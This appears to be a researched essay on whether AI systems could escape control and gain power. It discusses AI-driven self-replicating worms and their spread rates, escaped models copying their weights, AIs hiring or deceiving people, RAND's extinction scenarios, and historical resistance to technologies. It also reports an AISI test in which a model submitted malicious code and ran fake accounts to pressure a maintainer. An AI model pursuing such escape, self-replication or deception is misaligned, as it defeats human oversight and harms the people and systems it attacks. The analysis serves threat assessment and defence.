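An agent may not need its own bank account, because people are giving agents the use of theirs. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services, and found that tools that let an agent carry out transactions made up a growing share of new ones between December 2024 and July 2025. An identity check on the account's owner doesn't stop an agent from misusing access the owner has given it. Such misuse is hard to classify as either ceded control or direct acquisition, because the owner agreed to the access but not to what the agent did with it.

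### What computer worms show

Software has been taking over machines without their owners' consent for decades. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In 2017 the WannaCry worm locked up hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year another worm, NotPetya, did more than $10 billion of damage. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that a fix for the flaw both worms exploited had been available for months.

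Both worms spread without anyone's permission and with very little intelligence. Each carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws it relied on was enough to interrupt its spread. Guan and colleagues tested whether an AI could remove that weakness by building a worm that used a 2025 open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine. They released it 15 times into a sealed network of 33 machines. In seven days it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. Only 44% of break-in attempts succeeded, but when one copy failed, others kept trying.

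The worm could also use flaws discovered after the model's training ended. On three machines with weaknesses disclosed in 2026, it read the public warnings and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Public warnings normally help defenders more than attackers because they tell defenders what to fix. That advantage shrinks if a worm can act on a warning within days and a hospital takes months to fix the flaw.

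As in the Palisade experiment, the network was easy to attack. Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one weakness and installed no antivirus software, firewalls or intrusion detection. They also deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide. In the main runs, the copies used a shared pool of chips that the researchers supplied. In a separate test, installing the model on newly captured machines succeeded 68.8% of the time.

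Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on a threshold like the one for an infectious disease. Each copy must produce more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. Let *n* be the number of machines a copy attacks before its removal, *q* the share of those machines that are both weak enough and powerful enough to host it, and *p* its success rate against such machines. The average number of new copies is then

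*R* = *n* × *q* × *p*

and the outbreak dies out if *R* stays below 1.

Air and colleagues measured *p* at 9% for copies of their larger open model trying to spread a second time. They also cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If a copy attacks one machine an hour, it attacks 240 in 10 days, so *R* = 21.6*q*. The worm would keep spreading as long as about 5% of the machines it tried were suitable. If companies removed each copy within a day, 46% would have to be suitable, and if they removed it within 11 hours, the worm would not keep spreading even if every machine were suitable. These figures are only a rough guide, because the 9% comes from undefended targets and the 10 days from human intruders, but they suggest that faster detection could stop an outbreak even if many machines stayed vulnerable.

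### Whether the usual defences would hold

Police and technology companies often break up a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a criminal's control, by seizing or blocking the servers that send its orders. That works less well if every copy of the malicious program can act without orders. Guan and colleagues note that their worm had no single point of control whose removal would stop it. It didn't use a commercial AI service either, so no AI company could cut it off by closing an account.

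But most machines on the network were too weak to run the model, so the worm's copies on them had to send their queries to captured machines with powerful chips. Only 5 of the 33 machines were meant to supply such chips. Cleaning the captured ones would have left the other copies unable to plan, unless they could reach another machine with a model on it. Defenders could therefore concentrate on a fairly small number of expensive machines, whose owners have good reason to notice when someone else is using them.

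The larger model in the Palisade experiment also takes up about 119 gigabytes, so copying it produces a large transfer. Air and colleagues warn that such transfers are routine in companies that work with AI, and that the agents used several different methods. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, far less than most companies take to investigate an alarm, so monitoring would probably have to stop suspicious transfers automatically, before staff investigate.

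Identity checks by banks and cloud providers apply when an AI opens an account, and early RepliBench results suggest that they were once a real obstacle. They don't stop an AI that runs on stolen machines, uses an account somebody else opened, or gets a person to pass the check for it. Stricter checks would still make it harder for an escaped AI to gain resources by seemingly legitimate means, and would push it towards break-ins, which leave more evidence.

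Defenders can use the same models. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker exploits them, which is the approach Kapoor and Narayanan favour. But defenders have little time. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. Once they do, neither bans from OpenAI's service nor the safeguards AISI switched off for its test will keep these abilities from dangerous users.

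### From a foothold to large-scale power

An AI that had copied itself to a few hundred poorly guarded servers would be running without permission, where its developer couldn't switch it off. By the three tests, it would still need human cooperation, because somebody pays for the servers and their electricity. But the owners wouldn't know they were helping, and could stop only once they found out. Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise therefore looks false for small amounts of computing power and access, at least where defences are weak.

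Large-scale power is much harder to get this way. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of machines but had almost no power in the sense used here, because it could only block the machines from being used. NotPetya caused $10 billion of damage, but companies recovered. An intruder on a hospital's network can stop the hospital from working far more easily than it can make the staff do what it wants. Once the staff notice the intruder, they can disconnect the machines and go back to paper.

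The cost of computing power also limits how far a hidden AI could grow. Karnofsky imagined 300 million copies running for a year. Running each on one A100 would cost between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion in total. Even at $500 per copy, the total would be $150 billion, and the chips and electricity would be very hard to hide. To grow this large, an AI would have to either operate openly, with customers and suppliers who wanted to keep dealing with it, or have already defeated anyone who might object.

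Attacks are cheaper to scale than a hidden workforce. At $168 for each network, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 runs like those in AISI's test. Most real networks would differ from Zero Energy and some would have alert defenders, so far fewer than 6,000 attacks would succeed. But an attacker who wanted to disrupt many organisations at once could do so even with a low success rate.

A small group of copies could also become more dangerous without growing. Air and colleagues note that an escaped system might switch to a different model to make itself cheaper to run. It could equally switch to a better one whenever a developer released new open weights. If defenders failed to find it in the first year, they might face a much more capable system in the second, though its aims could have changed with the model.

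## Whether AI needs people to act in the physical world

An AI that copies itself onto stolen servers still needs people to house, power and repair those servers. Some writers find this reassuring, arguing that an AI that destroyed people would also destroy itself, and that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would know this.

### The case from dependence

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in 2023. Three of the four were at universities in Montreal and one was at Google. They observe that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they think none of this describes current AI. For example, AI doesn't compete with people for energy, raw materials or chips, because people supply it with all of them.

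Before an AI could treat people as a useless drain, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, the building of data centres, the laying of internet cables, and the logistics connecting them all. Until then, Richards and colleagues think, AI needs people much as people need the plants that produce oxygen, and a superintelligence would presumably see that and try to preserve humanity. They therefore think mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, is much more likely than competition. They also expect full automation of the economy to take a long time, with each major step giving people a chance to intervene.

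Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that if people died out, server bills would go unpaid, squirrels would chew through fibre-optic cables, water would get into radio equipment and cooling fans would break. It also argues that if an AI tried to kill everyone, millions of people would fight back by smashing computers and robots, and others would retreat to islands and mountains and hold out for generations.

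A weak species can be safe beside a stronger one that benefits from it. People could probably wipe out bees, which sometimes sting them, but they have good reason to protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Bees don't need to bargain for this protection or understand it. An AI that knew what people did for it might protect them for the same reason.

An AI that depended on people as a beekeeper depends on bees could keep them alive and still control them. A beekeeper decides where the bees live, takes their honey, and might keep fewer of them if a machine could pollinate crops more cheaply. The Mercatus essay predicts that AI will domesticate people, as people domesticated wolves. It describes several AI systems that survive by finding and rewarding human partners, and notes that these partners could equally be called vassals.

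Writers who appeal to AI's dependence on people often combine two claims that need separate support. The first is that an AI that wants to go on existing will leave people alone because it needs them. The second is that an AI's machines will fail once enough people have died, whatever the AI wants. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments in debates about AI risk, records one speaker making the second claim. The speaker expects superintelligence to arrive before AI that can sustain itself without human infrastructure, and argues that if such a superintelligence caused civilisation to collapse, it would die out and some people would survive.

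Deterrence could prevent an attack altogether, but only if the AI cares about its future and foresees the consequences of its actions. The machines could break down even if the AI does neither, but that would help only the people still alive by then.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2025, examines how an AI might kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove this.

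The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Only complete extinction counted as success, so a collapse of society that left a few thousand survivors would be a failure for the AI. The team studied nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. The conclusions below are the ones The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes from the report, and the obstacles come mainly from Vermeer's article.

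| Scenario | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too spread out for the world's 12,000 or so warheads to kill them all, even with fallout and nuclear winter |
| Engineered disease | The team couldn't rule extinction out, or say whether it was likely | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
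| Deliberate heating | A true extinction threat | The AI would have to hide a huge industrial effort from international monitoring |

The number of people explains much of this. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The result on heating counted against the team's own hypothesis, since some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and could in principle make it uninhabitable. But the report says it is unclear what part AI would play in this. The team also concluded that none of the three extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

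Vermeer's team at RAND lists four things an AI would need in every extinction scenario. It would need the aim of causing extinction and control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep working without human maintainers, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. The team thinks an AI lacking any of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

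In RAND's analysis, the AI needs people's help at the start, though they don't have to know they're helping it, and it has to manage without them by the end. The analysis therefore gives institutions a good chance of stopping an extinction if they find out about it early, but it doesn't support the idea that an AI would need anyone's permission.

The result on nuclear war also depends on the size of today's arsenals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also says that a catastrophic nuclear winter seems unlikely even after a full exchange, but that it would be much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude larger. Such growth has happened before, as the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. Even a nuclear war that didn't cause extinction, which Vermeer calls cataclysmic, could be the worst event in history.

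The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had no reason to assume an advanced AI would use only three known methods. A reader responded that the group should then have described another. Both points seem fair, because RAND can't rule out a method nobody has thought of, and nobody can estimate the risk from one.

The group's more important objection is that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to pursue any other goals, including human extinction.

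The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. An AI without an army might kill as many people and get no surrender. But the objection does show a limit of the dependence argument. Conquerors usually need their subjects' work, which gives them a reason to keep people alive and obedient, but not to leave them free.

### Harms an AI need not survive

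Mass casualties, extinction and a lasting takeover make different demands on an AI, so dependence on people protects against them to different degrees.

| Outcome | Does the AI have to keep running afterwards? | What dependence does |
|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties | No | Deters an AI that wants to go on existing, and no other |
| Extinction | Usually, to reach the last survivors | Also makes an AI that doesn't care about its survival likely to fail |
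| Lasting takeover | Yes | Gives the AI a reason to keep enough people alive and working, but not to leave them in charge |

MIRI argues that almost any long-term aim gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. If so, the AIs most likely to seek power would also be deterred from attacking people for as long as they need people to keep them running. An AI with a short-term aim has less reason to attack anyone, but needing people would also deter it less. If its task ended with the attack, it wouldn't matter to the AI that its servers failed a month later.

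A faulty system wouldn't weigh the consequences. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could accidentally cause millions of deaths, for instance if a government built it into a nuclear strike system and it behaved unexpectedly. They think this is more likely with flawed systems than with superintelligent ones. They cite the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which needed only a list, stored on tape, of the conditions for setting off its bombs.

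When people direct the attack, the AI's dependence on humanity hardly matters. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, misuse can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy, because the people involved supply the aim and do whatever the software can't. Deterrence then has to work on those people. *Why They Disagree* records an argument that even capable groups avoid biological weapons because they couldn't protect themselves and because international agreements ban them. These reasons may restrain governments, which have populations to protect and reputations to lose, but would do little to stop a group that expected to die.

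The AI's breakdown is a better safeguard against extinction, because it applies whether or not the AI wants to live. But it wouldn't stop a harm that continues by itself. The gases in RAND's climate scenario would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, so the planet would keep heating even if the AI failed soon after their release. Making the gases would take a large chemical industry, though, which would need many workers until machines could run it.

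An AI that needs people may not need all of them. If it could keep its chips, power and spare parts coming with 100 million workers, it would depend on little more than 1% of humanity and have no practical reason to protect the rest. The number might be far higher, since chip factories rely on long chains of suppliers and other people would have to produce the workers' food. Still, Richards and colleagues treat humanity as a single unit when they compare it with oxygen-producing plants, while an AI might distinguish between the people it needs and everyone else.

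### Hiring people

Richards and colleagues consider the objection that an AI could get people to build power plants or deploy weapons for it. They answer that we should treat this like phishing, by teaching people to recognise manipulation and building software that detects it. This is good advice against deception, but an AI that pays people to do the work may not need to deceive them.

In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for jobs software can't do, such as collecting a parcel or checking that a shop is open. An agent can search for workers, post a job and arrange payment through the site's software connections. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that the site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. RentAHuman's page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

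There has been far less hiring than these figures suggest. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 job listings then visible. Most could be done remotely, and the median pay was $25 per worker. The listings had received 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 each. But only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker hired. One of the researchers tried a job that involved following an Instagram page and sent proof that he had done it, but the site never accepted his application and nobody paid him.

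A second study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), examined the site on 31 May. Of 779 listings that asked for real work, 48.5% required somebody to act in the physical world, and requesters had cancelled more than half. The site's competitors had almost no jobs. One had a single listing in May and another had none.

It is surprisingly hard to tell how many of the employers were machines.

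| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listings studied | 303 | 779 |
| Labelled as posted by a human | 300 (99%) | 676 (87%) |
| Labelled as posted by an agent or bot | 0 | 72 (9%) |
| Posted through connections meant for software | 99 (33%) | Not measured |

All 99 listings that arrived through software connections in February were labeled "human", so the labels were useless for identifying software then, and they may still have missed some of it in May. But a person can also post through a software connection, so the 33% isn't a count of independent AI employers. Mehta and Deshkumar found a few listings that looked like an agent's own work, including one for an urgent delivery, but they couldn't rule out that a person was behind them.

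It can be unclear whether an AI or a person is doing the hiring. *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) describes a job that got attention, in which a person earned $70 for standing in central Budapest for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. The employer was a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to see how the site worked. Parolari also reports that some workers got hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid.

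The company says it has moved on to larger projects. Its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes "operational experiments like an AI-managed laundromat" and lists a staff of three. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, warns against drawing general conclusions from these measurements until they have been repeated over time and on other sites.

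There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that people will do odd jobs for an employer they can't identify. In February, workers had no reliable way to tell whether they were dealing with a person or a program. Some of the jobs were plainly dubious. Mehta and Deshkumar found people offering to pay for fake accounts, information about particular places and the use of somebody's identity. People were willing to do such work before AI agents existed. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research that found this sort of abuse in about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for remote work.

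Simple filters could block the crudest requests. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after classifying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. A harder problem, raised in the review of AI agents, is detecting when several harmless-looking jobs add up to something harmful. One worker might rent a storeroom, another might accept a delivery there, and neither would have reason to refuse.

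Large organisations have hidden their purposes from workers. Most people on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. But they worked for a government that could guard its sites, censor letters and pay for years of labour. An AI hiring strangers for $25 would have none of these powers, and as its project grew, more workers, suppliers and neighbours could share what they knew.

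An AI also can't keep a chip factory running by hiring people for odd jobs. To do that, it would rely on the ordinary economy, where it may not need to recruit anyone. Power-station engineers don't ask who is using the electricity and will keep working as long as they are paid, so their cooperation continues by default. To stop cooperating, people would have to discover the AI's plan, agree on what to do and accept the losses from shutting things down.

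### Deceiving people and winning them over

Some help is harder to buy because the person who could give it would refuse if asked honestly. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better at persuading people to act against their own interests than trained humans who also use AI. If they're right, an AI probably couldn't talk a general into handing over an army.

But much of the help an AI needs isn't against the helper's interests. Someone who accepts $25 to photograph a building gets a reasonable deal, and any harm falls on others. Ordinary skill at persuasion may also be enough if an AI can talk to many people at once. Fraudsters already persuade people to hand over their savings, though each can speak to only a few victims at a time. An AI no better than they are could speak to thousands, and it would need only a few to agree.

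In AISI's test of July 2026, the model that submitted malicious code to a real software project also made fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer, the person who looks after its code. It was trying to influence someone it had no authority over by pretending to be several people. Many institutions rely on a single official or volunteer to refuse requests, and that person may judge a request partly by how many others seem to support it. The deception needed little eloquence and a human attacker could have done the same, so the test isn't evidence of superhuman persuasion.

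An AI might also win people's loyalty. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI systems could inspire loyalty in significant numbers of people, according to the Mercatus essay. The essay argues instead that many people would side with a rogue AI "so long as any damaging effects are other people's problems". It compares AI to urban motorways, which destroyed neighbourhoods when governments built them but are hard to remove now because so many drivers depend on them.

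People who depended on an AI would oppose shutting it down, as drivers defend a motorway they use to get to work, but dependence without loyalty wouldn't make them fight for it or break the law. A takeover that needed soldiers would require a stronger motive. People on X openly helped a chatbot by donating cryptocurrency, but giving a little money is a much smaller commitment than treason. Cortés's allies in Mexico joined him more out of hatred for the Aztecs than loyalty to him, and an AI might likewise find it easier to get help from people who share an enemy than to win their devotion.

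### How long machines will need people

In 2023, Richards and colleagues thought fully automated production, from mining raw materials to advanced manufacturing, was unlikely for the foreseeable future. They argued that robotics would keep lagging behind other AI because software has advantages that machines lack, such as the ability to be copied almost instantly.

One of the difficulties they had in mind remained in autumn 2026. Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, reports that robot makers were paying for this footage because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet the way language models learned to write. RentAHuman also says it collects data for robotics companies, so people hired for physical work are helping to train machines that might replace them. The demand for such data suggests that robots can't yet do skilled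 handwork reliably. But the companies evidently think money can fix the data shortage, and if they're right, the lag could shrink quickly.

The speaker recorded in *Why They Disagree* expects AI to become superintelligent before it becomes self-sufficient, so a very capable AI would still need people for a time. It could presumably shorten that period by helping to design better robots and factories. Building the factories would still take time, though, and new mines and power lines can take years.

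Self-sufficiency depends on whether machines can replace themselves as fast as they wear out. Suppose an AI controls a stock of machines and a fraction *d* of them fails each year. Without human help, the machines can build new ones equal to a fraction *b* of the stock. After *t* years, the stock is

(1 + *b* − *d*)^*t*

times its original size. The AI is self-sufficient if *b* is at least as large as *d*. If a fifth of the machines fail each year and they can build nothing, half are left after about three years. If they can replace half of the losses, it takes about six and a half years to reach the same point.

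These figures are invented, and a power failure could stop everything much sooner. The scarcest part also sets the limit, so machines that could make everything except advanced chips would still run out of working computers. But the calculation suggests that an AI that was nearly self-sufficient when people stopped helping might have years to close the gap, especially if it had stored spare parts or still had some people working for it. The breakdown claim is strongest today, when *b* is close to zero, and weakens well before *b* reaches *d*.

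In Mohseni's bargaining model, too, people would lose leverage with each job that machines learn to do, even if no single job is decisive.

This makes the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe harder to use. A fully automated mine would be easy to see, but it would look like any other investment in cheaper production, and its owners wouldn't want to stop. A government that wanted to keep AI dependent on people would have to identify the jobs in the supply chain that machines still couldn't do, and keep people in those jobs even after machines could do them. It would also need other countries to do the same, since an AI could buy its chips from any country that didn't.

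New technology might also let an AI bypass the supply chain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that living things show that rapidly self-replicating machines are possible in theory. A weed, for example, builds copies of itself from soil, water and sunlight, without a chip factory or a shipping company. If an AI could design machines that did something similar, it could become self-sufficient without first automating the human economy, and most of the checkpoints would disappear. But living things don't show that anyone can build such machines soon, or that the machines could run an AI.

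## What past technologies show about institutional resistance

If AI systems keep needing human workers and factories for some years, institutions will have at least that long to use the leverage this dependence gives them. We can judge partly from history whether they would turn down something so profitable. Governments, professions and protesters held back some valuable technologies for decades, but their resistance to others soon failed.

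AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. A technology that spread slowly because it was expensive or awkward to use doesn't count. It is often hard to tell whether people held back for ethical or practical reasons, even in the best-known American case.

### Nuclear power in the United States

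In 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Nuclear power has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s, as Jeffrey Heninger noted in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts, 2023). His case study of the industry, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), found that American utilities had completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

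Opposition to nuclear power began locally. In the early 1960s, protesters stopped a proposed nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations such as Friends of the Earth and the Union of Concerned Scientists. These groups faced a close alliance of electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a committee of Congress. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how new civil society groups and ambitious politicians broke up that alliance in the 1970s.

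Campaigners against nuclear power never won a national ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, created in 1975, kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger isn't sure whether activists intended this or whether the commission had no reason to care if anyone built plants.

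Utilities also had their own reasons to stop building reactors. By the end of September 1974, more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident, they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine because they expected to sell less power and some were short of money, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. By 1983, they had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered, and spent about $10 billion on the abandoned projects, according to POWER.

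People on different sides of the argument cite the same research. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* describes an analysis of 50 years of construction data, which found that changes in safety rules explained only some of the extra cost and that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points to the analysis's finding that indirect costs, such as the pay of engineers and managers, made up 72% of the increase for plants built between 1976 and 1988. It thinks regulation made the extra staff necessary. Both readings could be right, so we can't say how much of the long pause was caused by resistance.

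Heninger estimates the losses from the pause by supposing that nuclear plants built under looser rules had replaced coal plants in supplying a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power were $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, the switch would save $16 billion a year. Air pollution from coal kills about 25 people per million megawatt-hours, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year and save little money. These deaths had little effect on the politics, presumably because people dying of lung disease could rarely connect it to the lack of a nuclear plant.

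The pause now seems to be ending. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced its third permit of the year for an advanced reactor project in *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). TechRadar's *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site* reports that the project consists of four small reactors at a chemical plant in Texas, and that electricity demand from AI companies has helped revive the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists still objects, accusing the regulator of putting off critical safety questions. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that public opposition could disrupt the new projects if host towns carry all the risks.

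Other countries made different choices about nuclear power. The French government committed to it after the 1973 oil crisis, without public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear plants now supply about 70% of France's electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its four plants by 1990. Germany decided on its final nuclear phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011. A study that Heninger cites estimated that closing half of Germany's plants cost about $3.4 billion a year in higher operating costs and climate damage and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The study estimated the benefits, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, at $0.2 billion a year.

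### Refusals that lasted

In the late 1990s, European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops after environmental groups and many shoppers turned against them. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization and won in 2006. European farmers still grow very little of these crops, and since 2015 each EU country has been free to ban growing them. But Europe kept importing modified soya to feed its livestock, so it could refuse to grow the crops without giving up cheap meat.

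Opponents of supersonic airliners had an even easier task, because people on the ground could hear the planes. Congress cut off money for an American model in 1971, and in 1973 the US aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land. The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mostly over the Atlantic. It burned so much fuel that it might have failed commercially even without the ban. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the regulator to repeal the ban.

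Biologists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, and many countries forbid it. Many countries also forbid making heritable changes to a human embryo's genes. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. But the authorities acted only after the girls had been born. Acting that late is tolerable when a rule protects people one at a time, but it would be useless against a harm that nobody can undo.

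The longest refusal was by the Ottoman sultans, who did not permit printing in Turkish, which their subjects wrote in Arabic script, until almost three centuries after movable type began to spread through Europe in the 1450s. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul before 1500. *The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) attributes the delay to the sultans' finances. Religious authorities gave the sultan legitimacy, which made it cheaper for him to collect taxes, and printing threatened to weaken those authorities. European rulers had stopped relying on the Church in this way more than a century before the press appeared, so they had little reason to suppress it. The sultans allowed printing in Turkish in the eighteenth century, after they had found other sources of legitimacy.

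Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* links the delay in adopting the printing press to lower levels of education among the sultan's subjects, which outlasted the restrictions, though the press alone would not have produced mass literacy. Coşgel and colleagues note that the same rulers quickly adopted new military technology. Both policies helped the rulers hold on to power. An institution that can stop a technology may therefore do so for reasons unrelated to public safety. A modern government could likewise restrict chatbots that its critics use while buying AI for its army.

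### Machine breakers and code on T-shirts

In the 1810s, English textile workers known as Luddites broke into workshops at night and smashed the machines that were replacing them. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine breaking punishable by death, according to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*. The textile industry employed up to a million people, but no more than a few thousand were ever active Luddites. Most were skilled men protecting a trade that had taken them seven years to learn. Nearly everyone else stood to gain from cheaper cloth, and Parliament passed the measures against the Luddites by overwhelming majorities.

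In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found in *Rage against the Machines* (2020) that riots were more common where farmers had adopted the machines, and less common where labourers could find other jobs. The courts had 19 people executed and about 500 transported to Australia.

The riots partly succeeded, though. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines were not used as widely again for years. Farm labour was cheap, so many farmers probably lost little by going without the machines. A mill owner competing on the price of cloth would have lost much more by doing the same.

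The *Transformer* article predicts that opposition to AI will fail as the Luddites did, because most people will welcome cheaper legal advice even if junior lawyers don't. But it acknowledges that the lawyers, doctors and writers AI threatens have far more influence over politics and the press than weavers did, and make up a larger share of the population than ever before.

The best precedent for restricting software is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. In the 1990s, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the US government tried to keep strong encryption from criminals and foreign powers. Officials limited exports, proposed that every product include a back door for the government, and criminally investigated a programmer under arms export law. Protesters printed an encryption algorithm's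 code on T-shirts. The courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

Kapoor and Narayanan tell this story as a warning against heavy-handed government, but the facts are also discouraging for anyone who wants to contain dangerous software. The government had ample legal power and still failed to restrict encryption, because code short enough to print on a T-shirt is very hard to keep inside a country, and because businesses came to need encryption. It would have had the same difficulties even if encryption had been as harmful as officials feared.

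### Slow adoption without resistance

Electric motors spread slowly through American factories, though no movement or law hindered them. The economic historian Paul David described the process in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1900, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. It took roughly another twenty years for their share to pass half. Many owners at first put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The largest gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the whole factory, but this was seldom worth doing until the old building wore out.

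Long delays in adopting new technologies are normal. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay was shorter for newer inventions.

These figures support the argument that organisations will be slow to adopt AI, but they are very weak evidence about whether institutions can refuse it. A factory owner who keeps his boiler until it wears out, because replacing it early is expensive, hasn't judged electricity to be dangerous. He will buy electric motors as soon as they are profitable, and he won't have used the delay to prepare for the risks. Financial delays are easily confused with deliberate resistance. Cancelled nuclear reactors, for example, look the same in the statistics whether the utility lacked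 money or gave way to protesters.

### What researchers conclude about AI

Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from Heninger's work on nuclear power and from two other cases. One was a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet scientists and activists prevented even small experiments. The other was human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but the first one for covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

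In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) thinks social norms did much to restrain the use of past technologies, especially where enforceable rules supported them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk a fine, and doctors would also stop dealing with it. Regulators added to this restraint. They have good reason to refuse approval because they are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well.

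Norms against research can also depend on very few people. After the prominent atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen published a 2006 paper on cooling the planet, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Korzekwa doubts that a similar taboo could now take hold in AI, where many people have already built careers.

Korzekwa also noticed that limits on using a technology slow its development. At first, the cost of nuclear plants fell by a steady fraction with each doubling of total capacity, as the cost of solar panels still does. After about 1970, fewer orders meant less experience and fewer experiments with new designs, so nuclear power stayed expensive and attracted even fewer orders. AI development might be less sensitive to such limits, because a laboratory that can't sell its newest model can still use it for its own research and learn from that.

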